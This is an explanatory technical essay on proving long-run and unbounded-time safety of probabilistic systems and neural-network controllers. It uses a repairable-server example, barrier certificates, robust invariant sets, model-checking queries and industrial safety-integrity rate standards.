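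In that form, a repeated window does limit harm in the long run. Suppose that from every reachable state, the probability of a new harm within the next H steps is at most e, where e is less than one. Divide the run into consecutive windows of H steps. The probability of at least one harm in a given window is at most e. If one occurs, the system is again in a reachable state, with fewer than H steps of the window left, so the probability of another is also at most e. The probability of at least two is therefore at most e², and the probability of at least k is at most eᵏ. Adding these up gives the expected number of harms in the window:

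e + e² + e³ + … = e/(1 − e).

Dividing by the length of the window gives

long-run harm rate ≤ e/((1 − e)H).

With e = 0.01 and H = 1,000, this allows at most one harm per 99,000 steps on average. Harm may still be certain to happen eventually, but the requirement limits how often it happens, and passing it covers every later period as well as the first. The limit is only as reliable as the model, and the model's one-step errors need a separate allowance.

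The requirement is hard to meet because it must hold from every reachable state. Suppose the limit is 1% over 50 steps. The server's probability of an outage in that window is 0.0054 from Normal, which is within the limit, but 0.016 from Degraded, which exceeds it. From Degraded, the probability of an outage at the next step alone is 0.01, so even a shorter window cannot meet a limit below 1%, although the server spends only about 1.1% of its time in that state. The next table gives the smallest e that holds from every state, which is always the value for Degraded.

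| Window H | Harm from Normal | Harm from Degraded (e) | Resulting limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |
| 100 | 0.0108 | 0.0217 | 0.00022 |
| 1,000 | 0.1040 | 0.1138 | 0.00013 |
| 10,000 | 0.6668 | 0.6704 | 0.00020 |

The true rate is 1/9101, or about 0.00011 per step. Short windows give poor limits because the risk in Degraded dominates them, and very long windows give poor limits because e approaches one. A window of about 1,000 steps works well here, but only because harm is far from certain once the system is in Degraded. Many accidents pass through a state in which harm is almost unavoidable, such as a car already sliding towards a wall. If the system can reach such a state, e is close to one and the limit is useless, however rarely the system gets there.

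The 2021 condition is easier to meet. It requires that at each time t, the system stays safe over the following window with probability at least 1 − ε, as calculated from the initial state. This probability averages over the system's possible states at time t, so Degraded counts only in proportion to how often the server is in that state. But the average can hide clusters of harm. A system could meet a 1% limit while failing at every second step in one window out of a hundred. Its long-run harm rate would be about 0.005 per step, whatever the length of the window.

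Combining the two conditions avoids both problems. Let ε bound the average probability of a new harm in each window, and let e bound that probability only from states where harm has just occurred. The first harm in a window then has probability at most ε and each further one at most e, so the long-run rate is at most ε/((1 − e)H). For the server, which restarts in Normal after an outage, a 50-step window gives a bound of 0.00011, almost exactly the true rate. But computing ε requires knowing how often the server is in Degraded in the long run, so a fixed-horizon analysis is no longer enough.

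### Probabilities at chosen times

In its 2024 theory call for Dalrymple's programme, ARIA sought a formal language that would support certificates for "linear inequalities between probabilities of predicates at different points in time". A predicate is a yes-or-no property, such as "the server is down". ARIA left open whether the language should also support a richer probabilistic temporal logic.

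A bound on the probability of failure at one point in time can be far weaker than the same bound over a period. The probability that the server is down at step 1,000 is about 0.00011, while the probability of at least one outage by then is 0.104. A modeller can express the second probability as a property of a single step by adding to the state a flag that switches on at the first outage and stays on. It is then the probability that the flag is on at step 1,000.

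Inequalities of this kind can also express the repeated window. The requirement that a server in Degraded at step t has a new outage by step t + H with probability at most e is equivalent to

Pr(Degraded at t, and a new outage by t + H) ≤ e · Pr(Degraded at t),

which is linear in the two probabilities. The call also asks for statements that begin with "for all", so one certificate could in principle cover every state and every starting time. The people who write the specification still have to choose H and e. This part of the programme has since grown. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* reports moving £18 million from the fine-tuning of machine-learning models to the technical area that includes the language.

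The 2024 call also described a way to use a short horizon for a system that keeps running. Developers would train a backup controller that can take over from an advanced AI system and keep things safe. The backup's guarantee would have to cover every state that the AI system could reach within a short time, so the backup could still take over at the end of each short period. If it can then keep the system safe indefinitely, the short horizon limits only how far ahead the verifier has to check.

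## Proving safety for all time

Showing that a backup controller can keep a system safe indefinitely requires a proof with no time limit. Some researchers think every critical system should have such a proof. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, count a system as truly safe only if it stays out of danger however long it runs. They add that reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error in episodes of limited length, so a proof for unbounded time shows that the learned behaviour still works beyond the length of the longest training episode.

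On this view, a safety probability of zero is a reason to change the design rather than the requirement. The server's operator can change the design by permanently retiring some degraded machines, which raises the probability of never having an outage from 0 to 0.9.

### Certificates with no time limit

The barrier certificates of the previous section let the expected value of B rise by up to c at each step, so their bounds get worse with time. A certificate for all time is a function V of the same kind with c set to zero. V is never negative, it is at least 1 in every harm state, and from every safe state its expected value at the next step is at most its current value.

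The probability of ever entering harm from a starting state s is then at most V(s). This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. It also follows from the proof for barrier certificates, which with c = 0 bounds the probability of harm within n steps by V(s) for every n, so the same bound holds for unbounded time. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) traces the use of Ville's inequality in barrier certificates to early work on continuous-time systems.

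For the drifting walk, which goes up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3, the function V(x) = 2⁻ˣ is a certificate. It equals 1 at height zero, where harm lies, and its expected next value from height x is

(2/3) · 2⁻⁽ˣ⁺¹⁾ + (1/3) · 2⁻⁽ˣ⁻¹⁾ = 2⁻ˣ · (1/3 + 2/3) = 2⁻ˣ.

From height 10, the probability of ruin is therefore at most 1/1024, which is also its exact value.

The certificate stays valid if the probability of going up varies from step to step, as long as it never falls below 2/3. The looser certificate 0.6ˣ works as long as that probability is at least 0.625, but its bound from height 10 is about 0.006 instead of 0.001. An engineer who is unsure of the exact drift might well prefer the looser one.

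For the original server, no certificate gives a bound below 1. In Normal, the third condition requires V(Normal) to be at least V(Degraded), and the same condition in Degraded then requires V(Degraded) to be at least 1. If the operator retires some machines, we can set V to 0.1 in Normal and Degraded, 0 in Retired and 1 in Harm. These values meet all three conditions and give the exact probability of harm.

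In principle, the method can prove any true bound. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, state a standard theorem: if the probability of staying safe forever is at least p, some certificate has a starting value of at most 1 − p. That certificate is the probability of eventual harm from each state, which is unknown. For a finite chain, a linear program can compute it. For continuous states, engineers usually search among polynomials or neural networks, which may not include it. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) extends such existence results to systems that must reach a goal without harm on the way, and to whole sets of starting states at once.

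If a controller chooses the actions, the third condition only has to hold for the action it picks in each state. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2016) develops methods of this type for continuous states and for policies that may use the whole history. Its example is a power network in which two towns, each with a wind farm and an energy store, share a nuclear plant.

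### Robust invariant sets

Checking the third condition requires at least some knowledge of the transition probabilities. Wu and colleagues show that one question about unbounded safety needs only the range of the disturbances: whether staying safe forever has a positive probability from any state at all. They consider systems of the form

x[j+1] = f(x[j], d[j]),

where d[j] is a random disturbance, and make these assumptions:

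- The safe set X is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- The function f is known and continuous.
- The disturbances are independent draws from a single distribution, which may be unknown.
- The set D of possible disturbances is known and compact, and the distribution has full support on it, so disturbances close to any given point of D have positive probability.

A robust invariant set is a set S of safe states such that f(x, d) is in S for every x in S and every d in D. A system that starts in S therefore stays in S under any sequence of disturbances from D. The theorem is that some state in X has a positive probability of staying in X forever if and only if X contains a nonempty robust invariant set.

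One direction is immediate, because a system that starts in such a set stays there. For the other, let u(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from x, and suppose it is positive somewhere. Because f is continuous and X is compact, u reaches a largest value u* at some state in X. Let S be the set of states where u(x) = u*. For a state in S, u* is the average of u over the possible next states, with unsafe states counting as zero. No next state has a value above u*, so the average can equal u* only if the next state is in S with probability one. The system therefore stays in S forever with probability one, so u* = 1.

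This does not yet rule out disturbances of probability zero that push the system out of S. Suppose some disturbance d₀ does so from a state x in S. Since S is closed and f is continuous, every disturbance close enough to d₀ also pushes the system out from x. By full support, these disturbances together have positive probability, which contradicts the previous paragraph. So no disturbance in D can push the system out of S.

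The theorem does not apply to the drifting walk because the walk's safe region is unbounded. The survival probability approaches 1 as height increases but has no maximum, so the set S in the proof would be empty.

The condition is sharp, as a simple example shows. Suppose that at each step a controller halves a point's distance from zero, and then a disturbance of size at most D moves the point. The safe region runs from −1 to 1. If D is 0.5, the whole region is robustly invariant, since a point in it ends each step at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from zero. If D is 0.51, repeated positive disturbances close to the maximum would eventually carry the point past 1 from anywhere in the region. The probability of staying safe forever is then zero from every starting state, however rare such disturbances are.

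### Certifying safety from samples

A robust invariant set is often much smaller than the region from which the system is very likely to stay safe. Wu and colleagues therefore first find a robust invariant set S, then prove that the system will probably reach S safely.

The first stage is to find a function v that is negative outside the safe set and satisfies v(f(x, d)) ≥ γv(x) for every safe x and every possible d, with γ between 0 and 1. If v is nonnegative at one step, it is nonnegative at the next, so the states where v ≥ 0 form a robust invariant set.

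The second stage uses a function h that is at most zero outside the safe set and should grow by a factor γ > 1 at each step until the system reaches S. Let H be an upper bound on h over the safe states outside S. A run that starts with h at least β and keeps meeting the growth condition must reach S within K = ⌊log(H/β)/log γ⌋ + 1 steps.

Requiring growth under every possible disturbance can leave few or no states to certify beyond S. Wu and colleagues instead require it for M sampled disturbances, though still at every safe state outside S. If h has m adjustable coefficients, then

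M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

samples are enough. With confidence at least 1 − δ, a new disturbance then meets the growth condition with probability at least 1 − ε from every certified state outside S. The probability of reaching S within K steps, and so of staying safe forever, is at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. Here δ covers the chance that the samples were unrepresentative, while ε concerns future disturbances. The similar bound for an imperfect world model, (1 − ε)ⁿ, fell to zero as the horizon grew. In this one the exponent stops at K, because the system needs no further luck once it is in S.

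This was tested on nine systems with ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.001. The table shows the average share of the safe set that each method certified for four of these systems. The worst-case method runs both stages but requires growth under every possible disturbance.

| System | Robust invariant set | Worst-case method | Sampling, safe forever with probability ≥ 0.8 | Sampling, safe forever with probability ≥ 0.5 |
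|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a disc | 10% | 10% | 43% | 74% |
| Two interacting species | 67% | 79% | 89% | 92% |
| Jet engine | 65% | 65% | 89% | 90% |
| Six-dimensional system | 6.5% | 6.5% | 19% | 73% |

In the first system, a point roughly halves its distance from the centre of a disc at each step, with a disturbance that has more effect further out. The largest robust invariant set covers only a tenth of the disc, because a sequence of extreme but very rare disturbances could push the point outwards from anywhere else. In one run, which used 1,528 samples and took 179 seconds, the method certified about 87% of the disc. The guaranteed probability of staying safe forever was 0.97 for states with K = 1, 0.86 for K = 5 and 0.63 for K = 15.

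These figures are far below the true probabilities. From the point (0.45, 0), the method guarantees a probability of 0.94, but the system enters S at the next step unless the disturbance exceeds about 0.34, which has a probability below one in a million under the example's distribution. The guarantee is weak because 1,528 samples cannot support a much stronger one. Under the formula, lowering ε to one in a million requires about 46 million samples, and each one adds a constraint to the optimisation problem.

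The second stage can partly make up for a poor first stage. For the two interacting species, Wu and colleagues replaced a robust invariant set covering 66% of the safe region with one covering 12%. The largest certified region shrank only from 94% to 89%, although the system may take more steps to reach the smaller set, which would weaken the probability bounds.

### Neural-network controllers

Bacci and colleagues look for invariant sets when the controller is a neural network. Their method starts with all permitted initial states and repeatedly computes a set that contains every state the system could reach at the next step, for every disturbance within fixed limits. If a new set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, the system can't leave that union, and if the union contains no harm state, the proof is complete. If a set contains a harm state, the result is inconclusive, because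 the computed sets can include states the system can't reach. The procedure may never finish.

The shape of the sets can determine whether the proof succeeds. In one test, a car follows another and must not hit it. Rectangular sets bound each car's position separately, so they soon include collisions that could not happen. Octagonal sets also bound the gap between the cars, but they still bound the positions, which increase forever, so a new set never fits inside the old ones. The proof succeeded with a shape designed for the problem, which bounds the gap but not the absolute positions. The method computes each set by encoding the network exactly as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

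They tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning on three tasks:

- **Bouncing ball.** The controller must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it downwards. The method proved all 11 controllers safe.
- **Cruise control.** With exact sensors, the method proved 20 of 22 controllers safe. With errors of up to 0.05 in the measured gap and speed, it proved only 5 of 22.
- **Cart-pole.** The controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright. The method proved four of six controllers safe with time steps of 0.001 seconds and three of six with steps of 0.02 seconds. The authors removed the usual limits on the cart's position, so these proofs allow it to roll away indefinitely.

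The paper presents the drop in the cruise-control results as a loss of safety. Some of these controllers may be unsafe, but failing to find a proof of safety does not show that they are.

They also tried analysing the network by itself first and then using the results as rules for the whole system, but this failed in every case. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) makes the same point about the field, that checking a network alone is not enough because whether a policy is correct depends on its interaction with its environment over time.

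Bacci and colleagues describe their method as the first to verify neural controllers for unbounded time. This claim is debatable because *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018) had already used simulations to propose a barrier certificate for a neural controller that steers a ground vehicle along a path, then verified the certificate with an automated solver.

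Later work removed some of the restrictions. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) does not need a finite list of actions. For linear systems in continuous time, *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) shows that checking a small subset of a set's boundary points is enough to prove the set invariant. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) trains the network to keep the system inside a set that a verifier can certify.

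*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, describes another approach, called VerSAILLE. Engineers first use a proof assistant to show that a range of permitted control actions is safe for all time, then use that proof to derive a condition on the network. Any network that meets the condition inherits the guarantee. The method's developers demonstrated it on collision avoidance for aircraft. According to *Vancomycert*, most general tools that analyse a neural controller together with its environment still cover only finite horizons, because their approximation errors build up from step to step.

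### Bounded disturbances as an assumption

Robust invariance requires a limit on the disturbances, and critics can object that nobody has verified that the limit holds. In one of Wu and colleagues' test systems, the disturbances follow a normal distribution cut off at 26 standard deviations, which is even harder to test than the earlier cutoff at nine. With this cutoff, the sampling method certifies that the system stays safe forever with probability at least 0.8 from about 90% of the safe region. Without it, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state.

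A designer can sometimes enforce the limit. A current limiter restricts what reaches a motor, a mechanical stop restricts how far an arm can swing, and a filter can reject commands outside a permitted range. The designer can also state the limit so that others can check it. An operator who knows that a crane is safe in winds below a certain speed can measure the wind and stop work when it reaches that speed. A finite-horizon analysis with normally distributed noise also makes assumptions about extreme disturbances, but those assumptions are harder to notice because they are part of the distribution.

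This works best for disturbances that pass through equipment the designer controls, and doesn't work for other people's behaviour. In the cruise-control test, the car in front always drives at 28 metres per second. The proof covers every sensor error up to the limit, but it doesn't cover the driver in front braking, which no limiter on the following car can prevent. Limiters can also fail. It is easier to believe that errors will stay within a wider limit, but safety is then harder to prove, as the fall from 20 proofs to 5 illustrates.

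Even so, a proof for all time is useful when disturbances might exceed the limit it assumes. Suppose the system starts in a robust invariant set, and at each step the disturbance exceeds the limit with probability at most q. The system can leave the set only if this happens, so the probability of harm within N steps is at most Nq. If q is 10⁻⁹ and each step takes a second, this bound is about 3% over a year. The proof reduces a question about the whole system to how often one stated condition fails. People who reject the claim of safety forever can still use this result, but it covers only a finite horizon and requires evidence for q.

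### Harm that stops and systems that recover

If a system can't avoid harm forever under any believable limit, other properties of its endless runs may still hold with probability one, such as that harm eventually stops or that the system always recovers. Abate and colleagues give certificates for such properties, in work partly funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Their basic property is that the system visits a set of states A only finitely often or visits a set B infinitely often. If A is the set of harmful states and B is empty, this means that harm eventually stops. If A contains every state and B is Normal, it means that the server keeps returning to Normal. Combinations of these properties can express every requirement in linear temporal logic, a standard language for properties of infinite runs.

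The proof that A eventually stops happening uses a region J, outside A, from which the chance of ever returning to A is at most some number below one, say one half. A certificate of the type described above, with A as the harm, proves this bound if its value is at most one half throughout J. A second certificate proves that the system almost surely keeps visiting J. On each visit, the chance that A never happens again is at least one half, so A almost surely happens only finitely often. If the property holds only with some probability below one, a third certificate bounds the chance that the system leaves a region where the rest of the argument holds.

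The paper illustrates this with a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. When the gambler is in debt, the coin favours the casino, and the gambler loses each toss with probability (1 + ε)/2. There is no limit on wealth or debt. From a debt of k dollars, the probability of ever becoming solvent again is ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))ᵏ. With ε = 1/3, the debt follows the same drifting walk as before, so this probability is 2⁻ᵏ. The gambler almost surely ends up in debt forever. Earlier certificates of this kind could not prove this, because the expected time for the fair game to put the gambler into debt is infinite.

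The new rules are complete for chains whose states can be listed one by one. If a property has probability one, certificates exist that prove it, and if its probability is lower, certificates exist for bounds as close to that probability as desired. The paper does not settle whether its results extend to systems with a controller, and it does not yet automate the search for certificates.

These properties concern whether something happens infinitely often, not how frequently it happens. The repairable server almost surely returns to Normal infinitely often and has infinitely many outages. Both remain true when the technician prevents nine in ten of the outages that would otherwise follow from Degraded, although the average time between outages rises from 9,101 steps to 91,001.

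## Bounding the long-run rate of harm

These two servers both have infinitely many outages, but the average time between outages differs. We can therefore set a requirement on how often harm occurs instead of whether it ever does. If the limit is one outage per 50,000 steps, the server with the better technician passes and the other fails.

*Almost-certain eventualities and abstract probabilities in quantitative temporal logic* (McIver and Morgan, 2001) calls a probability "abstract" if we know only that it is neither 0 nor 1. In a finite system, this is enough to determine whether harm almost surely happens eventually, but how often it happens depends on the actual values of the probabilities.

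### The stationary distribution

A stationary distribution gives each state a probability π(s) that stays the same after one step of the chain:

π(t) = Σₛ π(s) · p(s, t) for every state t, with the π(s) adding up to one.

A finite chain with a single closed group of states has exactly one stationary distribution, which is zero outside that group. For the server with one-step outages, the equations for Degraded and Harm are

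π(Degraded) = 0.01 · π(Normal) + 0.10 · π(Degraded)

π(Harm) = 0.01 · π(Degraded).

So π(Degraded) is π(Normal)/90 and π(Harm) is π(Normal)/9000. Since the three values add up to one, the solution is:

| State | Stationary probability | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9000/9101 | 0.98890 |
| Degraded | 100/9101 | 0.01099 |
| Harm | 1/9101 | 0.00011 |

### From probabilities to frequencies

The ergodic theorem connects these probabilities with what happens along a single run. Let f be any function that assigns a number to each state. If a finite chain has a single closed group, then almost surely, from any starting state,

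(f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … + f(Xₙ))/n → Σₛ π(s) · f(s) as n grows.

Setting f to 1 in Harm and 0 elsewhere shows that the server spends 1/9101 of its time in Harm. Each outage lasts one step, so the server has one outage per 9,101 steps on average.

The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities never change, which is doubtful for a system that ages or receives software updates. For a chain with infinitely many states, it also assumes that the average time to return to each state is finite. It doesn't require the probability of being in each state to settle to a fixed value. If a program switches a variable between 0 and 1 at every step, these probabilities never settle, but the variable is 0 half the time. McIver (2001), in *A generalisation of stationary distributions, and probabilistic program algebra*, points out that a tester who looks only after an even number of steps might never see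 a 0. Similarly, an inspector who always visits a machine at the same point in its daily cycle could miss states that occur only at other points.

The renewal-reward theorem gives the same kind of result without requiring a Markov chain. It applies to a process that divides into cycles, each with a length T and a reward R, which can be any quantity that builds up, such as the number of harms or the cost of damage. Different cycles must be independent and follow the same distribution, although the first may differ. If T has a finite positive mean and R has a finite mean, then almost surely

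total reward / total time → E[R]/E[T].

A cycle can start each time the server returns to Normal after an outage. Each cycle then contains one outage and lasts 9,101 steps on average. If an outage costs €500 on average, the long-run cost is about 5.5 cents per step, however much the cost varies from one outage to the next. The theorem would not apply if each outage left the server a little weaker, because later cycles would tend to be shorter.

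Harm can continue forever even when its long-run rate is zero. Suppose a system has a hazard of 1/t at step t, starting from step 2, and recovers immediately from every harm. The expected number of harms is about 13.4 in the first million steps and grows without limit. If the harms are independent, the system almost surely has infinitely many of them, but they become so rare that their average rate tends to zero.

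The long-run rate also does not depend on any finite part of the run. A system that fails at every step for a century and then behaves like the server has the same long-run rate as the server. A fixed-horizon requirement, by contrast, covers the initial period but nothing after its last step.

### Mean time to harm

Reliability engineers often state the mean time to harm instead of the rate. Let h(s) be the expected number of steps until the first outage, starting from state s. Then

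h(Normal) = 1 + 0.99 · h(Normal) + 0.01 · h(Degraded)

h(Degraded) = 1 + 0.89 · h(Normal) + 0.10 · h(Degraded).

The solution is h(Normal) = 9,100 and h(Degraded) = 9,000. The average time from one outage to the next is h(Normal) + 1 = 9,101 steps, because the server spends one step in Harm before it returns to Normal. In general, if a finite chain has a single closed group, the mean time between visits to a state s in that group is 1/π(s).

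A degraded server is on average only 100 steps closer to an outage than a healthy one, because only one fault in 90 leads to an outage. A fault arises after an average of 100 steps in Normal and lasts an average of 10/9 steps, so the expected time from Normal to an outage is 90 × (100 + 10/9) = 9,100 steps.

When the mean time to harm is 9,100 steps, about 63% of servers have their first outage sooner than that. The mean can also be infinite for a system that often fails. In the earlier example, the operator retires some degraded machines for good, so one server in ten has an outage before retirement. The first outage, when there is one, comes after 910 steps on average. But nine servers in ten never have one, so the mean time to harm is infinite. The long-run rate is zero because every server eventually retires. The expected total number of outages, 1/9 per server, describes this system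 better than either figure.

### Time in harm, entries into harm and harms per task

The share of time spent in harm equals the number of entries into harm per step only because each of the server's outages lasts one step. If outages lasted longer, the share of time would be greater than the number of entries per step.

| Average length of an outage | Average time between outages starting | Entries into harm per step | Share of time in harm |
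|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 9,101 steps | 0.000110 | 0.00011 |
| 10 steps | 9,110 steps | 0.000110 | 0.0011 |
| 9,100 steps | 18,200 steps | 0.000055 | 0.5 |

Very slow repairs halve the number of entries per step, because a server that is already down cannot go down again. An operator could therefore meet a limit on entries by neglecting repairs. Limiting the rate of entries per step of operation, not counting steps spent in Harm, would prevent this. This rate is 1/9100 in every row, the reciprocal of the mean time to harm.

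The rate of harm per completed task can change even when the rate per step does not. Suppose the original server completes one task per step in Normal and one every two steps in Degraded. Between outages it spends an average of 9,000 steps in Normal and 100 in Degraded, so it completes an average of 9,050 tasks per outage. If the operator halves the workload and faults still arise as often as before, outages per step stay the same but outages per task double. Presumably, someone living next to a chemical plant would care about accidents per year, and a customer sending a single job to the server would care about failures per job.

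Even a correct long-run average may not show whether a system works when it is needed most. *Verifying the long-run behavior of probabilistic system models* (Llerena, Böhme and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of checking whether a safety-critical system accepts a human's abort command, at any time, with high enough probability. If the server accepts this command only in Normal, it accepts a command sent at a random moment with probability 0.989. But operators are most likely to send the command when something looks wrong, and if they send it only in Degraded, the server never accepts it.

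### When the rate is random

The rate of harm can differ between a chain's closed groups. By Katoen's theorem, a run of a finite chain almost surely ends up in one of these groups, and its rate of harm is then that group's rate. Katoen also shows that the probability of visiting harm infinitely often equals the probability of reaching a closed group that contains a harm state. The long-run share of time in harm is therefore positive with that same probability.

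Suppose an installer sets up each server correctly with probability 0.9, and nobody ever changes the setup. A correctly installed server has one outage per 91,001 steps, and any other has one per 9,101. The expected rate is

0.9/91,001 + 0.1/9,101 ≈ 0.0000209,

or about one outage per 47,900 steps, although no individual server has this rate. If the requirement limits the expected rate to one outage per 40,000 steps, the servers pass. If it says that a server must stay within that limit with probability at least 0.95, they fail, because one in ten has more than four times as many outages as the limit allows.

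A system can also exceed the limit in expectation but meet it with high probability. Suppose that a server has a 0.001 probability of being faulty, that a faulty server has an outage every ten steps, and that other servers never have one. The expected rate is one outage per 10,000 steps, which is well over the limit, but 99.9% of servers are within it. Markov's inequality relates the two requirements, but only loosely. If the expected rate is r, the probability that the actual rate is at least k times r is at most 1/k.

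Limiting the expected rate makes sense for a company that runs thousands of independently installed servers and pays for every outage, since its total will be close to the expectation. A hospital that depends on one server has more reason to limit the probability of a high rate.

A tiny change to the model can remove the randomness. Suppose that at each step someone corrects a bad installation with probability 10⁻⁹. The correct setup is then the only one that lasts, so every server has a long-run rate of one outage per 91,001 steps almost surely. But at one step per second, the correction takes about 32 years on average, and until then a badly installed server has outages at ten times that rate. Like the probability of eventual harm, the long-run rate can depend on transitions too rare to matter in practice. A requirement can avoid this by also specifying a period, for example by limiting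 the expected number of outages in any year, whatever the setup at the start of that year.

### Logics for long-run averages

McIver shows with a small example that standard probabilistic temporal logics, such as PCTL, cannot express a long-run rate. A machine that is working will still be working at the next step with probability at least 2/3, and a broken one will be working again with probability at least 1/2. These are tolerances, and the actual probabilities may vary from step to step within them. In the worst case, the machine works for a share w of the time, where breakdowns and repairs balance:

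w · 1/3 = (1 − w) · 1/2, so w = 3/5.

The machine therefore works "on average at least 3/5 of the time", but no formula of the standard logic expresses this. These formulas give the probability, over all possible runs, that some event happens, but not how often the event happens within a run.

Tolerances also relax the ergodic theorem's assumption of fixed probabilities. Suppose the server's two probabilities of 0.01 are only upper limits, its probability of 0.89 is a lower limit, and it still cannot move directly from Normal to Harm. The long-run rate is then at most 1/9101, even if the probabilities keep changing within these limits.

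The argument that logics need long-run averages goes back at least to *How to Specify and Verify the Long-Run Average Behavior of Probabilistic Systems* (de Alfaro, 1998). De Alfaro argues that the specification methods of the time could not express quantities such as throughput, average response time or mean time between failures. To express them, de Alfaro defines an "experiment", a labelled graph that describes a pattern of behaviour, such as a request followed by either a grant or a rejection. The system performs the experiment infinitely often, and the requirement limits its average outcome or duration. This suits harms per task, since each task can be one experiment. De Alfaro adds experiments to existing temporal logics and gives algorithms for checking finite systems, including partly designed ones in which some choices are still open.

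Continuous stochastic logic (CSL), a relative of PCTL for continuous-time Markov chains, has an operator for the long run. In Abate's *Model Checking for CTMCs*, S≤b [φ] means that φ is true with probability at most b "in the long run". The operator also applies to discrete-time chains. The server satisfies S≤0.00011 [harm], since 1/9101 is slightly below 0.00011. This bounds the share of time the server spends in harm, but expressing a limit on how often it enters harm requires more than this operator.

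If a chain has several closed groups, S gives the expected share, which averages over the groups. A requirement on the probability of a high share takes more care to write. With b = 1/40,000, the obvious formula for the randomly installed servers is

P≥0.95 [ true U S≤b [harm] ],

which says that the server reaches a state with an acceptable long-run share with probability at least 0.95. But this is true before installation has even begun, because the expected share is already below b at that point. The formula has to exclude any later state with an unacceptable share:

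P≥0.95 [ true U P≤0 [ true U S>b [harm] ] ].

The inner part is true in a state if the chain has no chance of reaching a state whose long-run share exceeds b. Only correctly installed servers satisfy it, so the whole formula is false, as it should be.

### What the tools support

PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, includes the S operator. PRISM's *The S Operator* gives an example that requires the long-run probability of a queue being more than 75% full to be below 0.05. The program can also attach a reward to each state or transition and compute averages and totals, as PRISM's *Reward-based properties* explains. A reward of 1 on every transition into Harm counts outages, and a reward of 1 for every step measures time. With these rewards, the following queries cover most of the quantities above for a server that starts in Normal.

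| Query | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P=? [ F "harm" ] | Probability that an outage ever occurs | 1 |
| S=? [ "harm" ] | Long-run share of time in harm | 1/9101 |
| R{"outages"}=? [ S ] | Long-run number of outages per step | 1/9101 |
| R{"steps"}=? [ F "harm" ] | Mean time to harm | 9,100 |
| R{"outages"}=? [ C<=1000 ] | Expected outages in 1,000 steps | 0.110 |
| R{"outages"}=? [ C ] | Expected outages over unbounded time | infinite |

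The probability of at least one outage in 1,000 steps is 0.104. The expected number of outages is slightly higher because some servers have more than one. For the server that may retire, the mean time to harm would be infinite. PRISM returns infinity whenever the probability of reaching the target is below one, because a run that never reaches it usually keeps accumulating reward.

PRISM's manual restricts the S operator and long-run average rewards to Markov chains, so neither covers a model where a controller still has to choose actions. Storm, another model checker, has a long-run average operator, LRA. Storm's *Properties* describes queries for the minimum or maximum value in models with choices, which a designer needs when comparing policies.

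PRISM-games extends PRISM to games, in which several players choose actions. Its *Property Specification* includes ratios of long-run averages, which can express harms per task. It also distinguishes a limit on the expected average from a requirement that the average along a run meet the limit with probability one. In the example of the randomly installed servers, the outage rate meets the limit of one per 40,000 steps in expectation, but not with probability one.

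### Rates in safety standards

Engineers who certify equipment for years of continuous use already work with rates. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels for functions such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Each level is ten times as strict as the one below. The level depends on the probability of failure per demand if the function is needed at most once a year, and on the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it is needed more often or continuously. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a presentation from the 61508 Association, gives the ranges per demand, and Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, gives both scales.

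| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These are the per-task and per-time measures again, and the frequency of demands connects them. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that designers start with a tolerable accident rate and use the rate of demands to work out the permitted probability of failure. If a dangerous pressure arises once a year and the tolerable rate is one accident per thousand years, the valve that protects against it may fail on at most one demand in a thousand. For a safety function that acts continuously, the tolerable accident rate is the limit on dangerous failures per hour.

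A function usually depends on several components, and designers who follow Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* add the components' failure rates. If a sensor has 2 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, a controller 10⁻⁸ and a valve 5 × 10⁻⁸, the total is 8 × 10⁻⁸, which is within level 3. The components don't have to fail independently for this calculation to hold, because expected counts can always be added. A calculation for a redundant pair, where harm requires both components to fail, does need to account for common causes of failure.

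A function at the upper limit of level 2 averages one dangerous failure per million hours, or about one every 114 years. Over 20 years of continuous use, the probability of at least one such failure is about 16%. Even at the upper limit of level 4, an operator with 10,000 such functions would expect nearly one dangerous failure a year.

Aviation regulators set limits per flight hour. Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, lists the four ranges that the European regulator EASA uses for large aeroplanes:

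- **Probable:** more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.
- **Remote:** between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵.
- **Extremely remote:** between about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷.
- **Extremely improbable:** about 10⁻⁹ or less.

The permitted probability of a failure falls as its consequences get worse. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA's rules for vertical take-off aircraft allow a minor failure once in a thousand flight hours, but in the strictest category they allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion.

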